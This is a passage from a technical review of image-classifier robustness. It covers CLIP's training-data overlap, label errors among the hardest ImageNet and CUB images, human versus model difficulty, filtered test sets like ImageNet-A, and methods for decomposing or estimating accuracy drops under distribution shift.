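*Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) examined the overlap between common test sets and LAION, a public collection of captioned web images. Similarity to LAION clearly mattered for individual images. In the ImageNet-Sketch test set, CLIP correctly classified 69% of the sketches that had a near-copy in LAION and 35% of those that had no close match.

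They then removed 8.3 million training images that were closer to the test sketches than anything in ImageNet's training set, and retrained CLIP. Accuracy on the sketches fell from 50.2% to 44.8%, still far above the 14% or so that the ImageNet trend predicts for a model with the same ImageNet accuracy. Close matches therefore explain only a small part of CLIP's advantage.

The pruned data still contained many sketches and paintings of other things. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* estimates that at least 11 million renditions remained. The paper sorts LAION by style and trains CLIP on three collections of 57 million images each. The accuracies below are averages over several test sets, with images in the wrong style removed.

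| Training images | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Natural images, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Replacing less than a quarter of the training images more than doubled accuracy on renditions and barely changed it on natural images. Much of the difficulty of renditions therefore came from a lack of them in training. But CLIP models trained only on natural images kept their full effective robustness on ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet. Training on many styles doesn't explain that part of CLIP's advantage, though training on a wider range of ordinary photographs might.

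Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues separated the effect of variety from that of familiarity in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025). They trained CLIP mostly on natural images, added different mixtures of clip art, paintings and other styles, and tested it on sketches of a fixed group of classes.

| Added to the natural images | Accuracy on the test sketches |
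|---|---|
| Nothing | 19.5% |
| Other styles, but no sketches | 30.1% |
| Other styles, and sketches of different classes from the list of possible answers | 28.1% |
| Other styles, and sketches of classes outside that list | 36.9% |
| Other styles, and sketches that include the tested classes | 44.3% |

Training on other styles closed a little under half of the gap between the first row and the last, so a model can learn something about sketches without seeing any. But simple line doodles remained hard even after training on all the other styles. The third row is lower than the second, even though its training data includes sketches. Kempf and colleagues suggest that the model learned a shortcut, treating every sketch as one of the classes it had seen as sketches. New training data can therefore introduce a misleading cue as well as remove a difficulty.

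### Changing the training objective

Models trained on the same images can also fail differently if they learn from them in different ways. An ordinary classifier learns p(y|x), the probability of class y given image x. A generative classifier learns p(x|y), which describes what images of each class look like, and then uses Bayes' rule to find the most probable class. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, built such classifiers from diffusion models, the kind of network used in many image generators. Each classifier adds noise to an image, predicts that noise under each possible class, and chooses the class with the smallest average error.

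The idea is that an ordinary classifier can stop learning too soon, because once the background is enough to classify most training images with confidence, little error is left to make it learn about the object. A generative classifier has to account for the whole image, including the object. Li and colleagues trained every model from scratch, so extra data can't explain the results. The accuracies below are for the new hospital's tumour samples and for the group with the lowest accuracy in each of the other three datasets.

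| Dataset | Best ordinary method | Generative classifier | Above the ordinary trend? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (birds on unusual backgrounds) | 32.9% | 79.4% | No |
| CelebA (hair colour, which is correlated with gender) | 68.9% | 69.4% | Yes |
| Tumour samples from a new hospital | 78.3% | 90.8% | Possibly |
| Satellite images from later years | 31.8% | 35.8% | No |

The gain on Waterbirds is large, but the generative classifier was also more accurate in distribution and stayed on the same trend. Among the image datasets, generative classifiers showed clear effective robustness only on CelebA, where the best one barely beat the best alternative. Earlier work had found signs of effective robustness in similar classifiers on ImageNet-A.

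Li and colleagues also used simple artificial data to find out when the method works. When the true feature was very consistent within each class, a linear generative classifier made almost no use of the misleading one. When the true feature varied more, the generative classifier did worse than an ordinary one both in and out of distribution. It relies most on the most consistent features, which aren't always the right ones. The method is also far too slow for most uses, since the network must process many noisy copies of each image for every class.

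These results support the rival explanation more than a new scale of difficulty. A clear picture of a bird on the wrong background was hard for ordinary networks because they had learned to rely on the background, and it became much easier when the training objective changed. Fang and colleagues' finding that the objective hardly matters may therefore hold only for the objectives they compared.

### What broader training leaves unsolved

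Training on more varied images has made some old hard images easier. On ImageNet-A, where DenseNet-121 scored about 2%, the OpenAI CLIP model described above scores 31.4%. Any network that makes different errors from the one used to choose the photographs should show part of that increase. CLIP still misses more than two-thirds of these images, which people usually recognise.

The sketches with near-copies in LAION are better evidence that lack of coverage doesn't explain all of CLIP's errors. CLIP had trained on almost the same pictures and still misclassified 31% of these sketches. Some of the near-copies' captions may not have named the object, and some test labels may be wrong, so some of these errors may not come from images that are hard to recognise.

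In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) relabelled the test images of 625 ImageNet classes and tested 13 models. These included EVA-02, a strong classifier trained on ImageNet's labels, and several multimodal language models, which take pictures and text as input. Among images with a single correct label, the table compares those whose original ImageNet label was right with those whose original label was wrong. Accuracy is measured against the new labels.

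| Model | Original label right (16,177 images) | Original label wrong (1,894 images) |
|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | 96.4% | 26.8% |
| GPT-4o | 86.1% | 38.3% |
| Qwen3-VL | 77.8% | 37.9% |
| InternVL3.5 | 71.1% | 39.0% |

The ranking is almost reversed on the second group. EVA-02 may have learned the labelling habits that produced the original mistakes, while the multimodal models depended less on ImageNet's labels. This is further evidence that the order of difficulty changes with training. But none of the 13 models got more than 39% of the second group right, despite their very different training data, so these images have something in common that still makes them hard for models with broader training.

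The labels may be part of the problem. When annotators rechecked images where GPT-4o's predictions differed from the new labels, they adopted or added its prediction in about half of the single-label cases, so the true accuracies could be higher. GPT-4o also dates from 2024, and Kisel and colleagues left out GPT-5 because of technical problems with access, so these figures don't show what the strongest models of late 2026 would miss.

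The evidence suggests that new data removes much of the difficulty of classifying renditions. A smaller set of ordinary photographs seems to stay hard, since models with broad pretraining correctly classified only about a tenth of the images that every older model had got wrong. A stronger test would run current models on the roughly 2,400 images that every model in Andreassen and colleagues' testbed misclassified, after people had checked the labels without seeing any model's answers.

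## Label errors, ambiguity and human difficulty among the hardest images

Difficulty measures that count wrong answers depend on the labels, so when an image is mislabelled, every model that recognises the object is marked wrong. If a new test set has the same kinds of labelling mistake, some of its images will seem hard for the same reason. Label errors can therefore look just like lasting difficulty, because very different models miss the same images in each test set.

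As models improve, wrong labels account for a larger share of their apparent errors. Suppose that 4% of a test set's labels are wrong and that a model always fails on those images. If it also misses 20% of the others, wrong labels account for 17% of its apparent errors. If it misses only 2% of the others, they account for 68%. Meding and colleagues, whose networks were right about 69% of the time, found that label errors explained little of what every network missed. Reviews of stronger models have found many more label errors, and the difference in accuracy may be why.

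### What reviewers find in the images

Three studies examined the images that models keep getting wrong. In *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022), Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues reviewed the remaining mistakes of two leading ImageNet models by hand. In *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024), Peychev, Müller and colleagues wrote a program that sorts mistakes by cause and ran it on 962 models. In *Elusive Images* (2024), Anderson, Gwilliam and colleagues trained 30 models on each of several datasets of similar-looking classes, such as bird species, and studied the images that all 30 misclassified. Together, the studies describe six main causes.

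| Cause | Example | Would better labels remove the error? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | A bee-fly, which is a kind of fly, labelled "bee" | Yes |
| Several valid labels | An ox with a barn and a fence, labelled only "ox" | Yes |
| Overlapping classes | An African elephant that a model calls a "tusker" | Yes |
| Small or hidden object | A distant bird | No |
| Unusual view or setting | A hammer standing upright outdoors, taken for a shovel | No |
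| Plain model failure | A piece of dough taken for a jigsaw puzzle | No |

Vasudevan and colleagues tested ViT-3B, a vision transformer with three billion parameters, pretrained on a large Google image collection and fine-tuned on ImageNet. They used 20,000 ImageNet images for which experts had already listed all the valid labels they could find. Judged against those labels, the model was 96.3% accurate and made 676 mistakes. Five of the researchers reviewed these mistakes and discussed the cases on which they disagreed. One of the mistakes was labeling a plain yellow car "taxi". The reviewers identified the city from a bridge in the background, looked up its taxis, and found that the model was right.

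In 298 of the 676 apparent mistakes (44%), the model's answer was correct or debatable, or the original label was wrong. The other 378 were real mistakes. In a sample of 100 apparent mistakes on ImageNetV2, 53 were real.

| Kind of mistake | Example | ImageNet (378 mistakes) | ImageNetV2 (53 mistakes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confusion of similar classes | A wall clock taken for a sundial | 64.0% | 66.0% |
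| Object that belongs to no ImageNet class but resembles one | A chinchilla taken for a hamster | 14.3% | 9.4% |
| Spurious correlation | "Desktop computer" for a desk with a monitor and mouse but no computer | 13.8% | 15.1% |
| Unusual example of its class | A stove taken for a hamper | 7.9% | 9.4% |
| Share of all these mistakes that were "major" | | 40.7% | 41.5% |

A major mistake is one that would be obviously wrong to anyone who understands the classes. The similar proportions on ImageNet and ImageNetV2 support the claim that the same kinds of image remain hard after a mild shift. Label problems also affected similar shares of the apparent mistakes on ImageNetV2 (47%) and ImageNet (44%). But with only 53 mistakes, the margin of error on the share of major ones is about 13 points, so the comparison could have missed a sizeable change.

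The figures for spurious correlations give only a rough idea of how much misleading cues matter in ordinary photographs, because the reviewers inferred the cue from a single image and did not test whether changing the background would change the classifier's answer. They also used this category for answers that simply didn't resemble the labelled object.

Correcting the labels didn't remove the overlap between the models' mistakes. The second model, Greedy Soups, made 341 apparent mistakes on the relabelled images and shared about 170 of them with ViT-3B. If the models' errors were independent, they would have shared about six. But Greedy Soups correctly classified 209 of the 378 images that ViT-3B apparently got wrong, so more than half of the images that were hard for one leading model were not hard for the other.

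Some ImageNet test images are hard to match to their official label but barely harder than average to recognise. Vasudevan and colleagues found 797 test images that had been accidentally duplicated, pixel for pixel, in the training set, always with a different label. A ResNet-50 that was 76% accurate overall matched the test label on only 27% of them, partly because it had trained on the conflicting labels. After the researchers removed the training copies and retrained the network, it still matched only 40%. When they accepted any valid label, it scored 82% on these images and 85% overall.

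### Sorting errors automatically

Manual review takes too long for hundreds of models, so Peychev and colleagues automated it. Their program tries possible explanations for each error, from the mildest to the most serious, and stops at the first that fits. It first accepts answers that name an equivalent or broader class, or another object in the image. It then checks whether the error comes from confusion within one of 161 groups of similar classes, an object that belongs to no ImageNet class, an unusual example, or classes that often appear together, such as skis and ski masks. It classifies any remaining error as an unexplained failure.

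Missing labels explained up to 60% of top-1 errors, where a model's first choice differs from the single ImageNet label. Unexplained failures fell faster than top-1 errors as models improved. For man-made objects, unexplained failures' share of the remaining errors fell about three times as steeply once top-1 accuracy passed roughly 80%. Better models therefore made fewer and milder mistakes. If a fixed set of baffling images were holding all models back, unexplained failures should have made up a growing share of the errors.

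The program is more reliable for some causes than for others. Of ViT-3B's 378 real mistakes, it left unexplained 62 that human reviewers had categorised, and its category matched theirs for 73% of the rest. But it identified only seven of the 52 mistakes that the reviewers attributed to spurious correlations. Its finding that such correlations explain up to 15% of the best models' errors on man-made objects is therefore weak evidence about the rival explanation. The "unexplained" label also doesn't measure visual difficulty, because the program would count a confusion between two similar bird species as explained even if they were very hard to tell apart.

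### Elusive birds

Anderson and colleagues trained six kinds of classifier five times each and called an image elusive if all 30 models misclassified it. In CUB, a dataset of 200 bird species, about 220 of the 5,794 test images (3.8%) were elusive. Bird experts had found wrong labels on 262 of the test images. For 129 of these, the correct species was one of the 200, and 72 of the 129 were elusive. With corrected labels, all 30 models were right on 49 of the 72, and eight stayed elusive.

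These corrections reduced the elusive share of the dataset to 2.7%, or about 156 images. Some of those still have no correct answer available, because the other 133 mislabelled images show species outside the dataset. All 30 models agreed with the wrong label on 27 of them, presumably because the birds resemble the species named, so a bad label can also make an image look easy. At most 106 of the 133 can then be elusive. Setting aside those and the eight mislabelled images that stayed elusive after correction leaves at least about 42 elusive images with no known label error. (The paper's own count of 129 elusive images in this group can't be right, since 129 and 27 add up to more than 133.)

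The researchers built iCub to test the same models on harder photographs. It contains 16,876 pictures of the same 200 species from iNaturalist, a website where volunteers check one another's identifications. It has a larger share of elusive images than CUB, a smaller share of easy ones, and many more small or distant birds. The models tended to do worse on smaller birds, which fits the mixture account, in which a shifted test set contains more images of a kind that was already hard. But the evidence is limited, because size was only weakly related to difficulty on iCub and hardly at all on CUB. Anderson and colleagues list pose, occlusion, distracting backgrounds and poor lighting as other likely causes but did not measure them.

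### Whether people struggle with the same images

Human accuracy gives a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on any model's training data. Recht and colleagues asked nine graduate students to label roughly the hardest 5% of images in CIFAR-10 and in their new test set, ranked by how many models misclassified them. The students averaged 77% on the 500 original images and 78% on the 115 new ones. The hardest new images were therefore no harder for people than the hardest originals, although each student's score on the new images has a margin of error of about eight points.

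The students still got more than a fifth of the images wrong, even though the researchers who inspected the new set's hardest images judged them all recognisable. Some of these tiny pictures may be hard for people as well as models, but the experiment can't confirm that because the students didn't label any easy images for comparison.

People can often tell which images a network will get wrong. Meding and colleagues showed people pairs of images, one that all their networks classified correctly and one that all of them missed, and asked which was easier for a neural network. People chose correctly 81.4% of the time, against 50% for guessing, with individual scores from 72% to 89%. This doesn't show that people misclassify the same images themselves, and the test only compared images from opposite extremes of difficulty.

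A follow-up experiment with eight observers gives some idea of what they might have noticed. Average network accuracy was 64% on images with a clear main object and 37% on those without one. It was 61% on images with normal presentation and 34% on very odd ones. The number of objects correlated with accuracy at −0.37, accounting for only about 14% of the variation. An image without a clear main object may be hard only because its label names one of several visible things, so part of this result could be due to ambiguity rather than visual difficulty.

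The link between human and machine difficulty is weaker when researchers compare actual errors. In *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors*, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2023) ranked 10,000 CIFAR-10 images for each of 13 models by how many of the other 12 models classified them correctly. The model's accuracy rose with a slope of 1.00 from the images that no other model got right to those that all of them did. Human accuracy rose with a slope of 0.08, or about eight percentage points over the same range.

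Ranking the images by human difficulty gave a different result. Both people and models were less accurate on images that people took longer to label or disagreed about more. Images that are hard for people thus tend to be hard for models, but many images are hard only for models. The experiment may overstate this contrast because its human annotators were right only about 82% of the time. Many of their errors were probably slips that had little to do with the picture, and random slips would flatten the slope of human accuracy.

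People and models also find different classes hard. On 1,000 ImageNet images that Vasudevan and colleagues relabelled, the best human scored 99.0% on objects and ViT-3B scored 98.1%. On living things, where many classes are closely related breeds or species, the human scored 95.4% and the model scored 97.4%.

### How long people need to look

Accuracy is a rough measure of how hard an image is for people, because they eventually recognise almost everything. In *How hard are computer vision datasets?*, Mayo, Cummings and colleagues (2023) therefore measured how long people need to see an image to recognise it. They showed viewers 4,771 images from ImageNet and ObjectNet, cropped around the object, each for 17, 50, 100, 150 or 250 milliseconds, or for ten seconds. A meaningless pattern then appeared to interrupt visual processing, and viewers chose among 50 classes. An image's minimum viewing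 time is the shortest exposure at which most viewers recognised it.

In a laboratory test of 200 of these images, people were nearly 100% accurate when they had ten seconds, but most models did much worse on the images that people needed longer to recognize. A ResNet-50 also learned those images later in training and reached its final prediction for them in deeper layers, and smaller alterations were enough to make it misclassify them. But these three measures combined predicted which of three viewing-time groups an image belonged to only 47.7% of the time, so model-based difficulty scores are a poor substitute for human ones.

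ObjectNet is about as hard for people as ImageNet, with nearly the same spread of difficulty, but models do far worse on it. This is a problem for the mixture account if human viewing time defines its groups. With equal proportions of easy and hard images, a model's accuracy should be the same on both datasets unless it falls within the groups. Accuracy did fall within the groups, and for most models it fell more on images that people took longer to recognise. Most of the drop on ObjectNet must therefore come from something that doesn't slow people down, such as unfamiliar viewpoints or the loss of misleading cues. On ImageNetV2, by contrast, human selection frequency explained most of the drop.

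CLIP models were a partial exception, since larger versions narrowed the gap between the two datasets on hard images as well as easy ones. Cropping also limits the comparison by removing clutter that might have made some of the original photographs hard for people.

### Generated images with planned difficulty

Photographs differ in many ways at once, so it is hard to tell why one is more difficult than another. Huang, Ojha and colleagues (2025), in *Do Vision Models Develop Human-Like Progressive Difficulty Understanding?*, used image generation to vary one attribute at a time. The language model GPT-4 wrote descriptions at three levels of difficulty, and the image generator DALL-E 3 turned them into pictures. For occlusion, an easy picture might show a whole golden retriever, while a hard one might show a dog under fallen leaves with only its snout and one eye visible. The set has 36,000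 images, with 12 for each combination of 100 ImageNet classes, ten attributes and three difficulty levels.

The researchers grouped the pictures into 12,000 sets of one easy, one medium and one hard picture. They then counted how often a model's answers fit the rule that it gets a picture right only if it also gets every easier picture in the set right. Four of the eight possible patterns of right and wrong answers fit this rule. All 12 models' answers fit it in at least 84% of sets, and those of CLIP models did so about as often as those of models trained on ImageNet.

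This sounds like strong evidence of a shared order, but much of it follows simply from accuracy being lower on the harder levels. Take an invented model that is right on 85% of easy pictures, 60% of medium ones and 25% of hard ones. Even if its three answers were completely independent, it would satisfy the rule 81% of the time:

0.15 × 0.40 × 0.75 + 0.85 × 0.40 × 0.75 + 0.85 × 0.60 × 0.75 + 0.85 × 0.60 × 0.25 ≈ 0.81.

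Huang and colleagues do not compare their scores with such a baseline. Their finding that every model's accuracy fell from easy to medium to hard is more informative, because the levels came from written descriptions and not from any classifier's mistakes. Ten people compared pairs from a sample of 900 images, and their judgments largely agreed with the levels (correlation 0.87). People and models therefore seem to agree about some broad causes of difficulty, such as hidden or tiny objects. However, the people judged which picture looked harder and did not have to classify it. The generator also made some mistakes, such as drawing the wrong breed of dog or leaving an object visible that should have been hidden.

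### How much of the difficulty is real

After expert review, 56% of ViT-3B's 676 apparent mistakes still counted as mistakes, and 155 (23%) were major. The share that reflects real visual difficulty probably lies between 23% and 56%. Most of the minor mistakes involve fine distinctions between similar classes, where knowing the class definitions can matter as much as seeing the object clearly. The range is wider for CUB's elusive images. About 71% remained elusive after the corrections, but only about 19% are certain not to be among the known label errors.

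Both estimates depend on judgement. The ImageNet reviewers were not specialists in animal species, and they checked only images that a model had apparently got wrong, so they would have missed wrong labels that matched the models' predictions. Most of the images they reviewed were mistakes made by a single model, and some would be easy for other models.

ImageNet-M comes closer to a set of images that are hard for good models in general. It contains 68 images with carefully checked labels on which at least three of four leading models made a major mistake. Most older networks, from AlexNet to the ResNets, got between 10 and 25 of them right, so even these images were not hard for every model. A fine-tuned version of CoCa, an image-and-text model with 91.0% accuracy on ImageNet, got 42 right. Any model whose own errors hadn't been used to choose the images was likely to do somewhat better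 than those four, but CoCa still got 26 clear, correctly labelled images wrong. For classifiers more accurate than CoCa, which dates from 2022, label errors are likely to make up a larger share of the remaining mistakes.

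## How to evaluate robustness when test images differ in difficulty

A classifier may score lower on a shifted test set because a larger share of the images are hard, because it is less accurate on images that are no harder than before, or both. Many claims about robustness depend on which effect is larger.

### Splitting a drop in accuracy

Splitting the drop requires a difficulty score that doesn't come from the tested model's own errors. Suppose that such a score sorts the images in both test sets into an easy and a hard group, with these invented results:

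| Group | Share of original set | Share of new set | Accuracy on original set | Accuracy on new set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80% | 60% | 95% | 90% |
| Hard | 20% | 40% | 50% | 35% |
| Whole test set | 100% | 100% | 86% | 68% |

As in the confusion-score example, the model would have scored 77% on the new set if it had kept its original accuracy in each group. Of the 18-point drop, 9 points therefore come from the larger share of hard images and 9 from lower accuracy at equal difficulty. In general, if group i has shares α_i and β_i in the original and new sets, and the model has accuracies a_i and b_i on it, then

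drop = Σ (α_i − β_i) a_i + Σ β_i (a_i − b_i).

The mixture account assumes that the second sum is close to zero.

The split depends somewhat on the order of the calculation. Using the new accuracies to measure the effect of the changed proportions gives 11 points for the proportions and 7 for lower accuracy. In *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) avoid choosing an order by comparing accuracies on a third, shared distribution. Each group's weight in that distribution is proportional to α_i β_i/(α_i + β_i), where α_i and β_i are the group's shares of the two test sets, so groups that are common in both sets count most. In the example, the shared distribution is 72% easy and 28% hard, and the model's accuracy on it would be 82.4% at the original accuracies and 74.6% at the new ones. Lower accuracy at equal difficulty therefore accounts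 for 7.8 points of the drop, and the changed proportions for the other 10.2.

The shared distribution also helps when a group appears in only one of the test sets. If the original set has no cartoons, nobody can calculate how much accuracy on cartoons has changed, so cartoons get a weight of zero in the comparison at equal difficulty, and their effect counts as part of the change in proportions. Cai and colleagues apply their method to other features, such as a network's internal representation of an image, but the formula works for any information attached to the images, including a difficulty group. If there are no ready-made groups, they train a second classifier to tell original data from new data, and give the most weight to examples that it can't confidently assign to either.

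The right remedy depends on whether the training data contains any examples like the new ones. In one example, Cai and colleagues predicted employment from census records in which people aged 25 or under were overrepresented. Giving more weight to the people over 25 already in the data raised accuracy on the general population from 69% to 80%. When the training data contained nobody over 25, reweighting was impossible and only new data helped, raising accuracy from 66% to 73%.

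They also examined two classifiers of satellite images, an ordinary one and one trained to represent old and new images in ways that are hard to tell apart. This training reduced the drop in accuracy due to unfamiliar representations, but accuracy fell further on images with familiar ones, so the second classifier did no better overall.

When accuracy drops on new data, lower accuracy on equally difficult images may come from misleading cues, wrong labels in the new set, or difficulty groups so broad that the new "hard" images are harder than the old ones. Part of the drop may also come from a larger share of hard images, which may itself be a result of the shift, as when a camera moves to a foggier place. The size of each part can depend on the measure of difficulty, such as human selection frequency or viewing time.

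### Test sets made from earlier models' failures

Some test sets are hard by design because their makers kept only images that a particular model got wrong. To build ImageNet-A, Hendrycks and colleagues downloaded photographs of 200 ImageNet classes from sites such as iNaturalist and Flickr, and ran two ResNet-50 networks on ten crops of each. They discarded a photograph if a network recognised the object in any crop or gave the correct class more than 15% confidence. They then limited each kind of confusion, such as a Persian cat taken for a lynx, to 15 photographs, and chose clear examples by hand. Of 81,413 dragonfly photographs, 8,925 passed the filter, 1,452 remained after the 15-photograph limit, and 80 entered the dataset.

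The ImageNet-A photographs were also hard for networks that were not used to select them. A newly trained ResNet-50 scored 2.2%, a ResNet-152 scored 6.1%, and DeiT-base, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, scored 28.2%. Ordinary classifiers usually reach at least 90% on standard ImageNet pictures of the same classes. Fine-tuning a ResNet-50 on four-fifths of ImageNet-A left its accuracy on the remaining fifth below 2%. This suggests that unfamiliarity alone does not explain the difficulty, although the network had only about 30 photographs per class to learn from.

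The filter bends the trend between ID and OOD accuracy. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* found the bend at ResNet-50's accuracy. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 on ImageNet scored close to 0.5% on ImageNet-A, the level expected from guessing among 200 classes. Among more accurate models, each additional percentage point on ImageNet came with at least eight more on ImageNet-A.

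A shared order of difficulty among models would produce such a bend. Models weaker than ResNet-50 would fail on almost every image it misses, while stronger models would correctly classify every image it gets right and some that it misses. If ResNet-50 misses 10% of ordinary images, a model that is one percentage point more accurate would recognise a tenth of those misses, and so score 10% on a test set made only of them. Accuracy on such a test set can therefore rise quickly without any special robustness.

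A model can also score well simply because its errors differ from the filter's. Suppose the filter and another model each score 80% on ordinary pictures. Both miss the same 15% of the pictures, and each misses a further 5% that the other gets right. On a test set of the filter's failures, the filter scores 0% and the other model 25%. If each missed 10% that the other got right, with both still scoring 80% on ordinary pictures, the other model would score 50% on the test set.

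This may explain an unusual result for diffusion classifiers, a kind of generative classifier. *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier* (Li, Prabhudesai et al., 2023) compared one with ordinary networks, all trained only on ImageNet.

| Model | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ObjectNet | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7% | 63.2% | 36.4% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-101 | 77.7% | 65.5% | 39.1% | 4.7% |
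| ViT-L/16 | 80.4% | 67.5% | 36.8% | 16.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | 81.2% | 69.6% | 39.9% | 20.8% |
| Diffusion classifier | 79.1% | 66.7% | 33.9% | 30.2% |

On ImageNet-A, the diffusion classifier's effective robustness was 15 to 25 points, depending on the version. It had none on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet, and its ObjectNet accuracy was the lowest in the table. Li and colleagues suggest that its errors may be less correlated with those of the ResNet-50 filter. One check would be to build a second test set from the diffusion classifier's failures. If ResNet-50 did unexpectedly well on that set, the two models would simply have different weaknesses.

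Filtered test sets can also become outdated quickly. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* gives the example of Swag, a language test filtered in a similar way. When it appeared, the best model scored 59% and a human expert 85%. Two months later, the language model BERT scored 86%.

*ImageNet-Hard* (2023) uses a stronger filter. It consists of images that a large CLIP model misclassified in all 324 attempts with different zooms. This was meant to remove failures caused only by a small or badly framed object. With the best zoom for each image, the older ImageNet benchmarks were still hard for models trained on ImageNet but no longer hard for models such as CLIP. Picking the best zoom requires knowing the answer, so this result shows that CLIP can recognise the object in some view, not that it would find that view by itself.

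The main limitation of ImageNet-A also applies to ImageNet-Hard, which favors models whose errors differ from those of CLIP, the model used to filter it. Strong filters also raise the share of wrong labels, so a low score on a filtered set should not count as evidence of visual difficulty until the labels have been audited.

Newer models do better on ImageNet-A, but how much better depends heavily on their training data. *LCA-on-the-Line* (Shi, Gare and colleagues, 2024) reports that one CLIP model scores 38.4% on ImageNet-A, although it scores only 64.1% on ImageNet. Scores from 2024 and earlier don't show how hard either filtered set is for the strongest classifiers of 2026.

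### Estimating accuracy without labels

The confusion-score prediction is one way to estimate accuracy from unlabelled images. *Agreement-on-the-Line* instead uses how often two models predict the same class, whether or not that class is correct.

The method first measures this agreement for many pairs of networks on both the original and the shifted images. It then fits a line to the agreement rates on the probit scale and applies the same line to each network's known ID accuracy. For ImageNetV2, the agreement and accuracy lines were close:

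probit of new agreement = 0.972 × probit of original agreement − 0.274

probit of new accuracy = 0.946 × probit of original accuracy − 0.309.

For a network with 80% accuracy on ImageNet (a probit of 0.842), the agreement line predicts 70.7% accuracy on ImageNetV2. The accuracy line, which requires labels, gives 68.7%, so the agreement line's estimate is about two points too high.

A refined version also uses each network's agreement with the others on the new images. Its average error was 1.1 points on CIFAR-10.1, 2.1 on ImageNetV2 and 3.9 on CIFAR-10.2. The average error was about five points on the wildlife photographs and the tumour samples from a new hospital, where accuracy doesn't follow a clear line. Agreement doesn't follow a clear line in those cases either, so checking it can warn, without any labels, that the estimate may be unreliable.

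The method doesn't need a large collection of separately trained networks. When it used saved versions of a single network from different stages of training, its average error was 2.2 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.6 on ImageNetV2. But it only suits neural networks, because the accuracy and agreement lines differ for older kinds of classifier such as nearest neighbours.

Shared errors can make the estimate badly wrong. Suppose two networks are each 85% accurate and agree on 90% of the original images. After a shift, a fifth of the images contain a cue that leads both networks to the same wrong answer, while their accuracy and agreement on the rest stay the same. Their overall agreement rises to 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 100% = 92%, but their accuracy falls to 0.8 × 85% = 68%. If every pair of networks behaved this way, the agreement rates would still lie close to a line, so the usual check would not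 detect the error.

*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten methods for predicting model accuracy without labels, using 1,444 trained models and 29 shifted datasets. Each method was scored on each dataset by the rank correlation between the models' predicted and true accuracies. A score of 1 means the method put the models in the right order, and a negative score means it tended to reverse them. The table shows the four methods with the best overall results.

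| Shifted test set | Agreement between models | Share of confident answers (ATC) | Same answer for altered copies (NI) | Predicted against original class proportions (COTT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| ObjectNet | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.53 |
| Tumour samples | −0.64 | 0.30 | −0.51 | 0.67 |
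| Waterbirds | 0.47 | 0.22 | −0.19 | −0.88 |
| CelebA | 0.16 | 0.39 | 0.03 | −0.83 |
| Chest X-rays | −0.53 | 0.05 | −0.79 | −0.85 |

The agreement method worked almost perfectly on ImageNetV2 but poorly on ImageNet-A. ImageNet-A's filter probably contributed to the difference, because it selected photographs that a common type of network misclassifies, and similar networks may agree on the same wrong class. Shi, Gare and colleagues also found large errors when they applied the method to ImageNet-A. They cite disagreement between model families as a reason, since their testbed mixed ImageNet classifiers with vision-language models.

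On Waterbirds, CelebA and the chest X-rays, Yu and colleagues tested only the group on which models usually do worst. In CelebA this group is men with blond hair. Most blond people in the training data are women, so models learn to use gender as a cue and classify blond men as not blond with high confidence. Methods that treat confidence as a sign of accuracy therefore fail on this group. These results are less precise than the others because they come from only 30 models per dataset and, for CelebA, 180 test images.

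A rank correlation also doesn't show whether the predicted accuracies are right. A method that overestimates every model's accuracy by ten percentage points can still have a rank correlation of 1. Label-free estimates are therefore most useful for choosing between models under a mild shift, and least reliable where misleading cues are likely. Even a few hundred labelled images from the new source could reveal a large error in the predicted accuracies.

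### Choosing what to compare with

Effective robustness compares a model with a trend, so it depends on which models define that trend. Shi, Gare and colleagues tested 36 image classifiers trained on ImageNet and 39 vision-language models. Within each family, ImageNet accuracy predicted accuracy well on most shifted sets, but the two families followed separate trend lines. A ResNet-50 scored 73.3% on ImageNet and 1.8% on ImageNet-A, while a CLIP model with a similar image network scored 57.9% and 21.8%. Across all 75 models, ImageNet accuracy explained 96% of the variation in accuracy on ImageNetV2, 27% on ObjectNet and 1% on ImageNet-A.

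Whether the CLIP model counts as unusually robust depends on whether the baseline includes other models like it. Instead of predicting out-of-distribution accuracy from two in-distribution test sets, Shi, Gare and colleagues measure how serious a model's mistakes on ImageNet are. Calling an ostrich a crane is a smaller mistake than calling it a lion, because ostriches and cranes are closer in a standard hierarchy of classes. Neither baseline suits every shift. The seriousness of mistakes explained 92% of the variation on ObjectNet and 70% on ImageNet-A, but only 34% on ImageNetV2, where ordinary accuracy worked much better.

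High effective robustness doesn't always make a model more useful. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* compares a hypothetical model whose accuracy falls from 80% to 75% under distribution shift with one whose accuracy falls from 90% to 76%. The first loses far less accuracy, but the second is slightly better on the shifted images. The paper therefore also measures relative robustness, which is how much a new training method changes the same model's accuracy on shifted images.

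Effective robustness and accuracy on shifted images can rank networks differently. On a test of neighbouring video frames, networks trained to resist tampering had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but the ResNet-50s among them were on average 8.5 points less accurate on the shifted frames than a ResNet-50 with ordinary training.

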